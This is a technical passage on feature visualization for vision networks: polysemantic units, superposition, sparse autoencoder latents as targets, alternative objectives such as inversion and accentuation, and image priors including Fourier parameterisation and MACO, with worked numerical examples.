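Curve detectors are a favourable case. Unit 55 of layer mixed4e, by contrast, responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and car bodies. Olah and colleagues found this by optimising several images that had to differ from one another, and the dataset examples were consistent with it. A researcher can specify this unit exactly as her target, but the optimised image still doesn't show one thing, because the unit responds to several.

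Such units, which researchers call polysemantic, become more common deeper in GoogLeNet. The appendix first mentions units with several unrelated concepts at layer 4d. At 4e it lists a unit that responds to turtle shells and fretted instruments, and another to satellite dishes and sombreros, which have similar shapes. By 5b, the last layer in the catalogue, the images are mostly "nonsensical collages".

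The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction instead of its own neuron (*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Suppose a layer has only two channels and, before the ReLU, a cat produces the activations (0.8, 0.6), a car (0.8, −0.6) and a leaf (−1, 0). The first channel's activation is 0.8 for both the cat and the car, so an image optimised for that channel may show either or both. But if the researcher weights the channels by v = (0.8, 0.6) and adds them up, the result is 1 for the cat, 0.28 for the car and −0.8 for the leaf, so the weighted sum mostly detects cats. The separation isn't perfect, because three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles.

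Single channels may have no special status if directions are what matter. *Feature Visualization* cites Szegedy and colleagues (2013), who found that random directions seem just as meaningful as single channels, and Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), who found that single channels are interpretable more often than random directions. Olah and colleagues say their experience broadly fits both findings, since random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than channels do.

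The two findings conflict less than they appear to. People may easily find something in common among the images for almost any direction, especially since many directions overlap with some real feature, as the first channel in the example overlaps with both cat and car. Bau and colleagues used a stricter test, which separates the good directions from the passable ones by checking how well each unit matches a broad set of labelled visual concepts.

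There is also reason to expect channels to match features better than random directions do. If a layer had no ReLU, the next layer's weights could undo any invertible mixing of its channels and leave the network's outputs unchanged, so the individual channels would have no special meaning. A ReLU acts on each channel separately, so such mixing generally changes the outputs, which may encourage features to align with channels during training.

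### Optimising for a direction

The simplest objective for a direction v is the dot product with the list of activations a at one position:

s(x) = v · a(x) = Σ_z v_z · a_z(x)

To target a single channel, v has a one for that channel and zeros elsewhere. Lucent offers the dot product for a single position, which again gives one copy of the pattern, and for all positions together, which gives many.

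A researcher can build v by hand. Olah and colleagues added a channel that responds to black-and-white images to one that responds to mosaics, and the optimised image was a black-and-white mosaic. She can also calculate v from data. Webb and colleagues grouped their cell images into clusters and wanted to see what set each cluster apart. They gave channel i the weight

w_i = ReLU( (m_i − M_i) / σ_i )

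where m_i is the channel's median activation in the cluster, M_i its median in the whole dataset and σ_i its standard deviation there. They then scaled the list of weights to length one. The ReLU drops channels that are less active in the cluster than usual, so the image shows what the cluster has more of, and never what it lacks.

The dot product equals the length of a times the length of v times the cosine of the angle between them, so an optimiser can raise it by making the activations larger without aligning them with v. The cosine alone, (v · a) / (|v| |a|), measures alignment and ignores size, so a barely visible pattern can score as well as a clear one. A common compromise multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine. DEEL-AI's software manual, on a page also called *Feature Visualization*, lists an exponent for the cosine with a default of 2.

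The cat direction from the two-channel layer shows the difference:

| Image | Activations | Dot product | Cosine | Dot product × cosine² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear cat | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A car, five times as strong | (4, −3) | 1.4 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| A faint cat | (0.08, 0.06) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The dot product ranks the strong car above the clear cat, and the cosine doesn't distinguish the clear cat from the faint one. Only the combination of the two ranks the clear cat first. The choice also affects how to interpret the image. Optimising the dot product shows what increases this weighted sum, whatever else the image activates, while optimising the cosine shows what activates these channels in these proportions and little else in the layer.

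All this assumes the researcher already has a direction worth studying. A layer with 500 channels has infinitely many directions, and in 2017 Olah and colleagues had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

### Latents of a sparse autoencoder as targets

Sparse autoencoders are now a popular way to find candidates. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that takes a layer's activations a, turns them into a longer list of numbers z, and rebuilds the activations from that list. In a typical version,

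z = ReLU( W_enc (a − b) ) and â = W_dec z + b

where b is a constant. Training minimises |a − â|² + λ Σ |z_l|. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most of the numbers at or near zero, so that a few active entries have to account for each input. Each entry of z is a latent. The hope is that an SAE trained on the two-channel layer would find three latents, one each for cats, cars and leaves.

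SAEs became widespread through research on language models, but they also work on image classifiers. Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the early layers of InceptionV1, which contain the curve detectors. At least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable were found to contribute to interpretable features. For layer 3b, Gorton used eight times as many latents as the layer has channels.

The dot-product objective also works for an SAE latent, with the SAE supplying the direction v. Before the ReLU, latent l equals w_l · (a − b), where w_l is its row of W_enc. This is the dot-product objective with v = w_l, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the gradient. In top-k SAEs, which keep only the k largest entries and set the rest to zero, a latent outside the top k has no gradient, so the researcher should optimise its value before the selection.

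In *SALVE* (December 2025), Vegard Flovik adapted ResNet-18, a small image classifier, to Imagenette, a collection of photos in ten classes. He then trained an SAE on the averages of the 512 channels in the network's last convolutional layer, each taken over all positions. The encoder has no ReLU, so each latent is a weighted sum of these averages plus a constant. Maximising a latent is therefore the same as maximising the activation along one direction, averaged over all positions.

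To choose a latent for golf balls, Flovik averaged each latent's value over the golf-ball photos and ranked the latents by the size of that average. A latent that is strongly positive on some golf balls and strongly negative on others averages near zero and ranks low. He then optimised an image for the top latent, with the penalties and random transformations described earlier. The image went from noise to circular shapes and then to objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

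Because the latents can be negative, a latent with a strongly negative average for golf balls also ranks high in this procedure. Maximising that latent would show what makes it positive, which is the opposite of its response to golf balls. The researcher has to check the sign of the average and minimise the latent if the average is negative.

The golf-ball image is a modest test of the idea because a single latent dominates each class in this network, so she may learn little from it that she could not learn from the class logit. Latents that classes share are more interesting. Flovik found one that responds to towers and is active on photos of both churches and petrol pumps. When he edited the network's weights to suppress it, accuracy fell for petrol pumps but hardly changed for churches, apparently because the network can also recognise churches by other features, such as stained glass.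 No class logit or dataset label corresponds to "tower", so a researcher could hardly have named this target in advance.

A latent also depends on the SAE, which is not part of the network under study. Flovik trained SAEs from ten different random starts and found that suppressing the main latent for a class had a consistent effect, but the latents could differ from one SAE to the next. Anyone who has the network can therefore find a channel from its number, but to find a latent they also need the particular SAE.

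### Choosing among thousands of latents

GoogLeNet had few enough channels that a person could browse a catalogue of them. Researchers can target any SAE latent exactly once they have found it, but an SAE can have over 100 times as many latents as the layer has activations. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) notes that matching each latent to a concept by hand is infeasible when there are more than 100,000.

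Ranking latents by class, as SALVE does, works for questions about classes. *ESSI* (2026) develops a semantic search over a vision model's latents, so a user can look for a concept directly. A language model can also describe the latents automatically. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives a vision encoder a blank white image, activates one latent artificially, and has a language model describe what the encoder then appears to represent. The usual method gives the language model a latent's top dataset examples, so it has the same problem as the bird on the branch.

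Search finds only latents for concepts that somebody thought to look for, whereas a person browsing the catalogue could come across a unit for turtle shells and fretted instruments. If a latent's description is wrong, the researcher may also pick the wrong target and miss the right one. An optimised image can show her that she picked the wrong latent, since it is made from the latent rather than the description, but it can't point her to a latent that the search left out.

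### Whether latents are cleaner targets than neurons

SAEs are worth this trouble only if their latents respond to one thing more often than channels do. Several papers measure this in vision models with the Monosemanticity Score. Pach and colleagues introduced it in 2025, in a paper whose title already gives their answer: *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes the score as an average of the similarity between images that activate a latent, weighted by how strongly they activate it. In outline,

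MS = Σ aᵢ aⱼ sim(i, j) / Σ aᵢ aⱼ

where both sums run over pairs of images, aᵢ is the latent's activation for image i, and sim measures how alike two images are. Suppose that two cats and a car all activate a unit equally, and that the cats have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the car. The unit scores 0.43. A unit that three similar cats activate scores 0.9.

The score makes comparison easy, and *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses it as the main measure for a new way of training top-k SAEs. But the score measures whether whole images look alike, so a latent that responds only to stripes could score badly if its top images show zebras, shirts and deckchairs. When the top images all show a bird on a branch, the latent scores well whether it detects the bird or the branch.

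*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that depends on which other latents are active in the same images. For example, a latent for birds' wings should often be active alongside latents for beaks and feathers. This removes the need for a separate measure of visual similarity, but it makes the stripes problem worse, because latents score higher when they appear in a consistent context, and an optimised image is supposed to remove context.

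*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) also complicates the view that neurons are poor targets. The researchers studied Rosetta Neurons, units whose responses recur in independently trained models. For OpenCLIP, a family of vision models trained on captioned images, they showed the language model GPT-5.4 the top 20 images for each unit and asked whether the images shared a single visual feature. At each model size, they tested five sets of 100 Rosetta Neurons and five matching sets of other units. As the models grew, the share judged to have a single feature rose among the Rosetta Neurons and fell among the others.

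The number of Rosetta Neurons grows more slowly than the network, roughly as the total number of units to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has four times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share falls by 60%. A large vision model therefore has more good single-unit targets than a small one, though they are harder to find by picking units at random. Researchers can find them by comparing two models, without training an SAE. Dravid and colleagues didn't test latents. A judge given only top images is also open to the same objection as the Monosemanticity Score.

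Latents can be complicated too. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained SAEs on a CLIP vision transformer and checked the first 100 latents of each layer by hand. They compared the patch where a latent was most active with the patches that caused the activation. At layer 22 the two differed for about 14% of the latents. One latent, labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background, but spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture caused the activation. It was active only when both were present.

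Such a latent may respond to a single situation rather than a single object. Somebody who looks only at where it is active would describe it wrongly. Optimisation helps because the gradient leads back to the pixels that cause the activation, wherever they are. In a transformer, every patch can influence every other, so an objective on a single position can change pixels in any patch.

These results don't show that an image optimised for a latent is easier to interpret than one optimised for a channel. SALVE's golf ball is a single image, for a latent chosen because it dominated its class. A fair test would use the same prior to optimise images for randomly chosen latents and channels of the same layer. People who don't know which images are for latents and which are for channels would then predict what new photos will activate each target.

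## Which question to ask of the target

After choosing a target, such as a channel, a class or an SAE latent, a researcher must decide what to ask about it. The usual question is "What activates this most?" because it is the easiest to write as an objective. Other questions need a different objective or a different starting image.

| Question | Objective or starting image |
|---|---|
| What activates the target most? | Raise s(x), starting from noise |
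| What suppresses it most? | Raise −s(x) |
| What different things activate it? | Raise s for several images and reward differences between them, or start from several kinds of photo |
| What activates two targets together? | Raise s₁(x) + s₂(x) |
| What does a layer keep of a photo? | Match the photo's activations, starting from noise |
| How would a photo have to change to activate the target more? | Raise s(x), starting from the photo, with a penalty for moving away from it |
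| What did one decision rest on? | Raise the summed activations of the neurons behind it |
| What does the network see as empty? | Bring a whole layer's activations to zero |

### Several images for one target

Running the same optimisation again from new noise doesn't reliably produce variety, as Erhan and colleagues found in 2009. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimises several images together and adds a diversity term, which rewards them for being different from each other. For images x₁ to xₖ, the objective is in outline

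J = Σₐ s(xₐ) + μC, with C = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos( vec(Gₐ), vec(G_b) )

where μ sets how much the diversity counts. Gₐ is the Gram matrix of image a, and vec writes the entries of a matrix as one long list. C is therefore the negative cosine similarity between the Gram matrices, added up over all pairs of images.

A Gram matrix has one row and one column for each channel of a layer. Its entry for channels i and j is

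G_{i,j} = Σ_{x,y} layerₙ[x, y, i] · layerₙ[x, y, j]

Each entry in the matrix is the product of two channels' activations at each position, summed over all positions. The entry is large if both channels are strongly active in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix shows which features occur together, but not where. Olah and colleagues took the idea from style transfer, which repaints a photo in the style of another picture.

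Suppose a layer has one channel for stripes and one for orange, and four positions in a row. Image A has orange stripes at the first two positions, so both channels have the activations (1, 1, 0, 0), and every entry of the Gram matrix is 2. Image B has colourless stripes at the first two positions and plain orange at the last two. Each channel is as active as before, but the two never overlap, so the off-diagonal entries are 0. The cosine similarity between the matrices of A and B is 0.71. Image C is image A moved two positions to the right. Its Gram matrix is identical to A's, so their similarity is 1. Moving a pattern therefore doesn't raise the term, though it easily could if the term compared pixels instead.

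For unit 143 of mixed4a, the possible dog-head detector, this term produced the eyeless images that suggested the unit responds to fur. It also produced an image with edges that curved upwards, so the direction of the curve can't be essential either. This reasoning assumes that all these images still activate the unit strongly. That is worth checking, because an image can score well by differing more from the others even if it activates the unit less.

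In later layers, the images can show different kinds of object. Unit 9 of mixed5a responds to balls, and the diversity term produces several types of ball that look quite different. A researcher who saw only one optimised image could have concluded that the unit detects just one of these types.

But the term rewards any difference, even one unrelated to the target. Olah and colleagues warn that it can make unrelated details appear, such as eyes. This matters less for unit 143, because the eyes appeared even without the term and the informative images were the ones that lacked them. The term can also divide things up unnaturally. For the ball detector, one might want footballs in one image and golf or tennis balls in others, but the images don't separate them clearly.

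### Starting from different kinds of photo

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, left the objective alone and changed the starting image. Their procedure for a class is as follows:

1. Run all the class's training photos, about 1,300 of them, through the network and record the 4,096 activations in the layer just before the class scores.
2. Compress each list of activations to 50 numbers, and then to a point on a flat map on which similar lists lie close together.
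3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. For each cluster, average the 15 photos nearest its centre, pixel by pixel.
5. Start activation maximisation from this blurred average instead of from noise.

Gradient ascent climbs a nearby peak rather than the highest one, which is otherwise a nuisance but here lets different starting points produce different images. For the class "grocery store", the results were rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and the shop front seen from the car park. For "bell pepper", they included a single red pepper on white and green peppers on the plant. Nothing steers a run from noise towards any one of these, and different parts of the image may develop into different peppers.

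The network gave some of the grocery-store images a higher confidence for "custard apple" or "fig" than for "grocery store". Many training photos of grocery stores show little except rows of fruit, so these images probably represented the class accurately. But an image optimised for one class can raise another class's score even more.

For a unit inside the network, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 photos out of 50,000 that activated it most. They concluded that units at every level respond to several kinds of input, and that later units do so more than earlier ones. The method isn't well suited to counting the kinds, because the user sets the number of clusters. With ten clusters, a unit that responds to two kinds of input still gets ten images.

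Clusters of real photos separate footballs from golf balls more naturally than the diversity term does. However, they can only provide starting points for kinds of input in the collection, a limitation they share with dataset examples. The diversity term needs no photos and could produce something that nobody has photographed. The clusters suit questions about how a unit responds to familiar images, while the diversity term suits questions about what else might activate it.

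### Two targets at once

To see how two channels work together, Olah and colleagues optimised one image to maximise the sum of their activations. If the channels are in the same layer, this sum is the dot product of the layer's activations with a direction that has a one for each of the two channels and zeros elsewhere, as in the black-and-white mosaic.

Maximising the sum doesn't guarantee that both channels respond. Activations of 10 and 0 score as highly as 5 and 5, so if one channel is easier to raise, the image may mostly reflect that one. A researcher can check this by reading both activations from the finished image. She could also maximise the smaller of the two, so that raising only the larger doesn't improve the score. She can also subtract one target from another to look for an image that raises the first and lowers the second, for instance one that raises a region of a modelled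 brain and lowers its neighbours. Such sums also work for text.

*Feature Visualization* also interpolates between channels. It optimises a row of images for

(1 − t) · s₁(x) + t · s₂(x)

with t going from 0 at one end of the row to 1 at the other. Separate runs could place their shapes anywhere, and the row would look disjointed. Olah and colleagues therefore added a small reward for similar activations in the lower layers, and they built each image partly from components that it shares with the others. The result is a gradual change from one channel's pattern to the other's.

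Part of that smoothness comes from these additions, so it isn't evidence that the network treats the two patterns as ends of a scale. The joint image shows what an input can look like when it contains evidence for both channels, but not how the network combines them, which depends on the weights of the next layer. Two channels could blend into an attractive image even if no later unit used both.

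There are also many combinations. A layer with 500 channels has 124,750 pairs, and Olah and colleagues point out that hundreds of directions actually interact at once.

### What a layer keeps of a photo

All the objectives so far ask for as much activation as possible. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, asked for a particular amount. They recorded all the activations of a layer for a photo x₀, started again from random noise, and looked for an image with the same activations:

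x* = argmin over x of [ |Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)|² / |Φ(x₀)|² + λR(x) ]

Here Φ(x) is the list of the layer's activations and R is the prior, which penalises extreme pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels. This method, called feature inversion, penalises an activation that is too high as much as one that is too low. Like DeepDream, it applies to a whole layer, but the researcher has fixed a target value for every unit.

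Suppose a layer has a single output, the sum of two pixels, and the photo has the pixels (3, 1), so the output is 4. The images (4, 0), (2, 2) and (1, 3) also give 4, so the layer has kept the total and lost the difference. The prior then favours (2, 2) because it is the smoothest. Unless the prior determined the result, the layer kept whatever the reconstructions have in common and lost whatever varies between them.

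Mahendran and Vedaldi tried this on 100 photos with a copy of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They recovered the photo almost exactly from the first few layers, and a faithful but increasingly blurred picture from the later convolutional layers. The layers after those gave a collection of parts that resembled the original without matching it. For a photo of a flamingo, the last layer, which outputs 1,000 class scores, gave several flamingos or pieces of them at different positions and sizes. That layer still carried information about what was in the picture, but much of the information about its position and size was gone.

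They also reconstructed an abstract pattern that belongs to none of the 1,000 classes, and even the last layer kept some of the pattern's distinctive features. Maximising class scores would hardly have revealed this.

The average error for the last layer was 8.5%, lower than for any earlier layer at the same setting of the prior, although the last layer's pictures looked least like the photo. The error compares activations, not pictures. The reconstruction's activations were 8.5% as far from the original's as the activations of two different photos typically are from each other. A layer that has discarded a lot of information is easy to match because many images produce similar activations. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly weakened the prior, the activations still matched very well, but the images barely resembled anything natural.

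In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to turn activations back into images. It recovered colours and rough outlines from the higher layers, and even from the class probabilities. But such a network can also learn what photos usually look like. If the probabilities indicate a banana, for example, it can fill in yellow whether or not the classifier kept the colour.

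Researchers still use inversion. *Hypersolid* (2026) applies it to show what a new kind of vision model retains, starting at 28 by 28 pixels and enlarging the image in stages to 224 by 224. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) uses it only to study the geometry of the space in which CLIP represents images.

### How a photo would have to change

In practice, people commonly ask about one particular photo, often one that the network has got wrong. The obvious approach, starting the optimisation from that photo, tends to fail in one of two ways. Without a constraint, new details appear all over the image, as in DeepDream. If a penalty keeps the pixels close to the original, the activation rises but nobody can see what has changed.

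*Feature Accentuation* (2024) measures closeness inside the network instead. It maximises

s(τ(x)) − λ · |f(τ(x)) − f(τ(x₀))|

where x₀ is the photo, f gives the activations of an early layer, and τ is a random crop with some added noise. Each step averages over 16 such crops, and the image and the photo always get the same one.

The paper explains why pixel distance works badly. Two plain grey images of 100 pixels, one with a brightness of 100 and the other of 104, are at a distance of 40 from each other. An image with stripes of both greys is only 28 from each. But to a person, the plain images look the same and the stripes stand out. Early layers contain edge detectors, which respond to the stripes but not to either plain image. A pixel penalty therefore allows faint patterns everywhere, while a penalty on an early layer's activations discourages them.

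If λ is too small, the whole image changes, and if it is too large, nothing changes. The useful range differs between networks but hardly between photos, so a researcher only has to find it once per network.

The paper uses the method to explain a classifier's mistakes. The classifier had labelled a barber's shop as a truck, and raising the "truck" score showed that a wrinkled curtain looked like the side of a truck. In a photo of archery labelled "chainsaw", the orange tips of the arrows became the saw's handle and the grey shafts became its blade. These explanations are plausible, and covering the curtain or the arrows could test them.

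The parts of such an image that changed are not necessarily the parts where the network already detected the target, though a viewer will naturally assume they are. When the researchers raised the "school bus" score of an iguana photo, the iguana changed a great deal, even though "school bus" was one of the classes that the photo suppressed most. A photo that already shows the target perfectly would hardly change at all. The amount of change therefore does not measure how much of the target was already there.

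To fix this, the researchers use a mask that reveals the changes only where the original photo supported the target. They find those regions with an attribution method, which estimates how much each region contributes. They scale the mask by comparing regions across many photos. If they scaled it within each photo, the iguana's most bus-like region would always show, however little it resembled a bus.

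They also tested whether the images help people. Nearly 300 people each saw 50 trials, one for each of 50 randomly chosen units in layer mixed4e of GoogLeNet. In each trial, participants had to say which of two image patches would activate the unit more. The task focused on awkward cases, where the patch to be explained activated the unit strongly but was unlike the top dataset example.

| Help given | Correct answers | Units for which it worked best |
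|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 17 |
| Top dataset example | 55.9% | 14 |
| Accentuated image | 58.4% | 22 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the accentuated images helped, but not much. For 17 of the units, people did best with no explanation. The paper gives p = 0.021 for the accentuated images' 2.5-point advantage over dataset examples, and standard errors of about 5 points. The p-value is inconsistent with those standard errors if they are for the averages. They may instead be for individual units, since we would expect an error of about 5 points from 98 people answering a single question.

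Neuroscientists have asked the same question of real neurons. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) used a computer model of vision to alter natural images to shift the activity of neurons in a high-level visual area towards a pattern chosen in advance. The activity shifted strongly in the intended direction, but by less than the model had predicted.

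### What one decision rested on

Accentuation needs a target, and a researcher who wants to understand a single prediction may not know which neurons to choose. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, from December 2025, finds them from the prediction itself. It gives each neuron j in a layer the score

(activation of j) × (average of ∂S(c)/∂zⱼ)

where S(c) is the logit of the predicted class and zⱼ is the neuron's activation. The average comes from scaling the whole layer up from zero to its actual activations in 100 steps and taking the gradient at each one. The method is called integrated gradients.

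Suppose a logit equals 2z₁ + 0.1z₂, and a photo produces the activations (3, 10). The second neuron is more active, but it contributes only 1 to the logit, while the first contributes 6, because the second has a much smaller coefficient. DeepDream would favour the second neuron because it weights neurons by their activations alone.

The researchers take the six neurons with the highest scores and optimise an image for the sum of their activations. For a photo that the classifier had labelled "cat", an existing method led to a description of the cushions around the animal, while the image from this method led to the description "whisker spots". A researcher can also run the method for a class that the network rejected. For example, if the network mistook a water snake for a stick insect, she can ask what in the photo counted towards each class.

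The researchers checked the optimised images for 1,000 photos by running them back through the classifiers. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, gave 92% of the images the same label as the original photo. For a vision transformer the figure was only 11%, but it rose to 99% when the researchers chose six SAE latents instead of six neurons. This is good evidence that latents are better targets than neurons in this transformer, at least for this purpose.

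It's weaker evidence that the images show what the network detected in the photo. The method picks neurons because they raise the logit of the class, so an image that activates them strongly should get that label. The scores are used only to select the neurons, so the sum treats a neuron that contributed a great deal the same as one that contributed much less. Any of the neurons can also raise the sum, so one that is easy to activate could account for most of the image.

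### An image that is empty to the network

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) uses an optimised image for a different purpose, which is to help test attribution methods. These methods mark the pixels that are supposed to matter most for a prediction. A common test replaces those pixels with a neutral filler and measures how fast the class score falls. But it isn't obvious which filler is neutral. Black, grey or noisy pixels look empty to people, yet for most of the common fillers, the classifier confidently predicted a class when the whole image was filler. When Picard and colleagues compared over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 photos, the ranking depended heavily on the filler.

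They therefore optimised an image x to minimise |f(x)|², where f(x) is the list of activations that the network's last layer receives and |f(x)|² is the sum of their squares. When f(x) is zero, the class scores consist only of the last layer's constant terms, which are the same for every image.

This is the DeepDream objective for one layer with its sign reversed. Weighting features by their current activation makes DeepDream hard to steer, but it is useful here because the most active features can fall the furthest. The researcher doesn't need to single out one feature, because she wants to lower them all.

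The images differ a great deal between networks, and an image that is empty to one network may not be empty to another. Picard and colleagues report that their filler removed information more effectively than the usual fillers and stayed closer to the network's training images. However, the objective applies only to the complete image. The test places pieces of that image inside a photo, and the objective doesn't ensure that a piece is as empty as the whole.

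### How often, and how weakly

No objective of this kind can show how often a feature is active, because that depends on which images the network is given. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* gives an example from a diffusion model, which creates a picture by removing noise in many steps. One SAE latent responded to human figures, and the researchers optimised images for it at three of those steps. The image with the strongest activation, 6.7, came from the step at which the latent was least often among the 20 most active. At another step the optimised image reached only 1.8. A researcher who used peak activation to judge where the latent was most often in the top 20 would have chosen the wrong step.

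Maximising also pushes activations far beyond their usual range. In the same diffusion model, one channel normally has activations between 3 and 5, but its optimised image reached 14.3. To find out what an activation of 4 means, a researcher could aim for that value by maximising −(s(x) − 4)². Usually a huge number of images would achieve this. One might show a faint copy of the pattern at the peak, and another something unrelated that the channel weakly responds to. The optimiser returns whichever is nearest to the starting image, so the researcher would need to look at real photos to find out which kind occurs in them.

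*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) studies neurons in the visual system of monkeys, using images from both ends of each neuron's activation range. For each neuron, a language model reads captions of the 15 images that activated it most and the 15 that activated it least, and proposes what distinguishes them. The low end shows what suppresses the neuron or fails to activate it, which the high end can't show, but the method still omits images that activate the neuron moderately.

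Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest asking for a whole distribution of images instead of one image. If p(x) is how common an image is in nature, they look for the distribution that stays as close as possible to p while reaching a chosen average activation. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

where β rises with the average that the researcher asks for, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Take a feature with an activation of 3 for golf balls, 2 for tennis balls and 0 for everything else, and suppose that these make up 1%, 4% and 95% of all images. Maximising shows a golf ball. With β = 2, the distribution contains 56% golf balls, 30% tennis balls and 13% other things, so the weaker response is visible too.

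Selecting all images above some threshold would be simpler, but a small change in the threshold can change the result abruptly. In the example, a threshold of 2.1 leaves only golf balls, while one of 1.9 gives a set in which four out of five are tennis balls. Zhou and colleagues prove that their distribution changes smoothly with β, and that for the same average activation it is never further from natural images than the thresholded set. But to use the formula on real images they need p, which nobody can write down. They rely on a diffusion model for it, so their images also depend on what that model has learned about photos.

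## How the prior shares control of the image

The diffusion model that Zhou and colleagues use is a prior, as are the smoothness penalties and random shifts of earlier methods. Every prior affects the pixels, so even a researcher who has chosen her target exactly doesn't fully control the image. She can't simply remove the prior, because it keeps the image readable.

### Why optimisation alone produces noise

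If a researcher optimises the image only to raise the target's activation, it fills with high-frequency patterns, which change from one pixel to the next. *Feature Visualization* reports that carefully tuning the step size doesn't help. A long run usually brings out some of what the neuron detects, but the high-frequency patterns still dominate.

Olah and colleagues don't fully understand why high-frequency patterns form, but they think strided convolutions and pooling are an important part of the cause. In a strided convolution, a detector moves across the image several pixels at a time. For example, a detector might add up three neighbouring pixels and move two pixels at a time along a row of seven. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 count twice, so the gradient of the total output is (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1). Gradient ascent then brightens some pixels more than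 their neighbours, although the detector only measures brightness. Pooling summarises each small block of values as one number. If it keeps only the largest value, only that value receives a gradient. In two dimensions, each strided convolution or pooling layer adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient.

The patterns are also closely related to adversarial examples, such as an altered image of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich". Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, note that the patterns appear less often in networks trained to resist such examples. This suggests that the noise comes partly from the network itself, not just from a failure of the search.

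### Penalties on fine detail

The most direct remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. If the differences are squared and summed, the penalty is 5 for a row of stripes (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), 1 for a sharp edge (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and 0.2 for a smooth slope from 0 to 1 in five equal steps. This suppresses the stripes, but it also penalises an edge five times as much as a slope.

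Blurring the image a little at every step has a similar effect, because it weakens high frequencies more than low ones. Both remedies add softness that didn't come from the target, and this most affects visualisations of units that detect fine mesh or sharp outlines. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, reduces the problem slightly.

Nguyen and colleagues show that penalising large pixel values amounts to assuming that images follow a bell curve around the average image. At each step, the penalty moves the image slightly towards that average, so areas that don't affect the target fade to a dull, uniform colour.

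### Random shifts and rotations

Another remedy is to transform the image slightly at random before each step, so that the objective becomes the average of s(τ(x)) over many random transformations τ. *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

This works because averaging a unit's score over small shifts of the image cancels fine patterns but keeps broad ones. In a row of eight pixels, for example, if a unit's weights are (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1), an image with the same stripes scores 8. After a shift of one pixel, with the last pixel moved round to the front, it scores −8, so the average is zero. If the weights are instead four ones followed by four minus ones, the matching image scores 8 before the shift and 4 after it, so the average is 6.

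The transformations favour images that still work after being transformed. Random rotations can therefore hide a unit's sensitivity to tiny changes in orientation, like that of the curve detectors, because an image that works only at one exact angle has a low average score.

The transformations also reduce activation a lot. When Fel and colleagues removed all of them from an older method on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the logit of the chosen class rose from 3.22 to 12.4, and the images became less like real photos of the class.

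### Fourier space and decorrelated colours

Any image is a sum of waves, with broad waves for large areas of light and dark and fine ones for detail. In photos the broad waves are much stronger. *Feature Visualization* optimises the waves instead of the pixels, and writes the image as

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

where z holds the numbers that the optimiser changes, w is large for broad waves and small for fine ones, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels.

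Suppose w is 1 for a broad wave and 0.1 for a fine one, and strengthening either wave in the image would raise the objective equally fast. The gradient for the fine wave's entry in z is then a tenth as large as the broad wave's. The resulting change to that entry is multiplied by 0.1 again when z is converted to the image. One plain gradient step therefore changes the fine wave a hundredth as much as the broad one.

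Olah and colleagues treated colour similarly. The red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in photos, so they measured these correlations in the training set and switched to colour coordinates that vary independently.

This change doesn't penalise fine detail or move the peaks of the objective, so a fine pattern can still form if the gradient consistently favours it. But it does affect which peak the search reaches and how far it gets in 2,560 steps. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether they had only sped up the search or had also added a regulariser. The images kept improving as they greatly increased the number of steps, which suggests that the search was just slow. But the method seemed to reduce fine patterns even with every other prior switched off. In practice, it gives a head start to broad shapes and to the colour combinations of ordinary photos.

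### MACO fixes the strength of every wave

On newer networks this head start isn't enough to keep the fine waves at the level found in photos. Fel and colleagues used the Fourier method to optimise ten images for each of the 1,000 classes of a vision transformer. On average, the images had far more energy in the fine waves than ImageNet photos do. The researchers hadn't seen this in older networks such as VGG.

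Their method, MACO, removes the choice. A wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photos and optimises only the phases:

φ* = argmax over φ of the average of s(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})))

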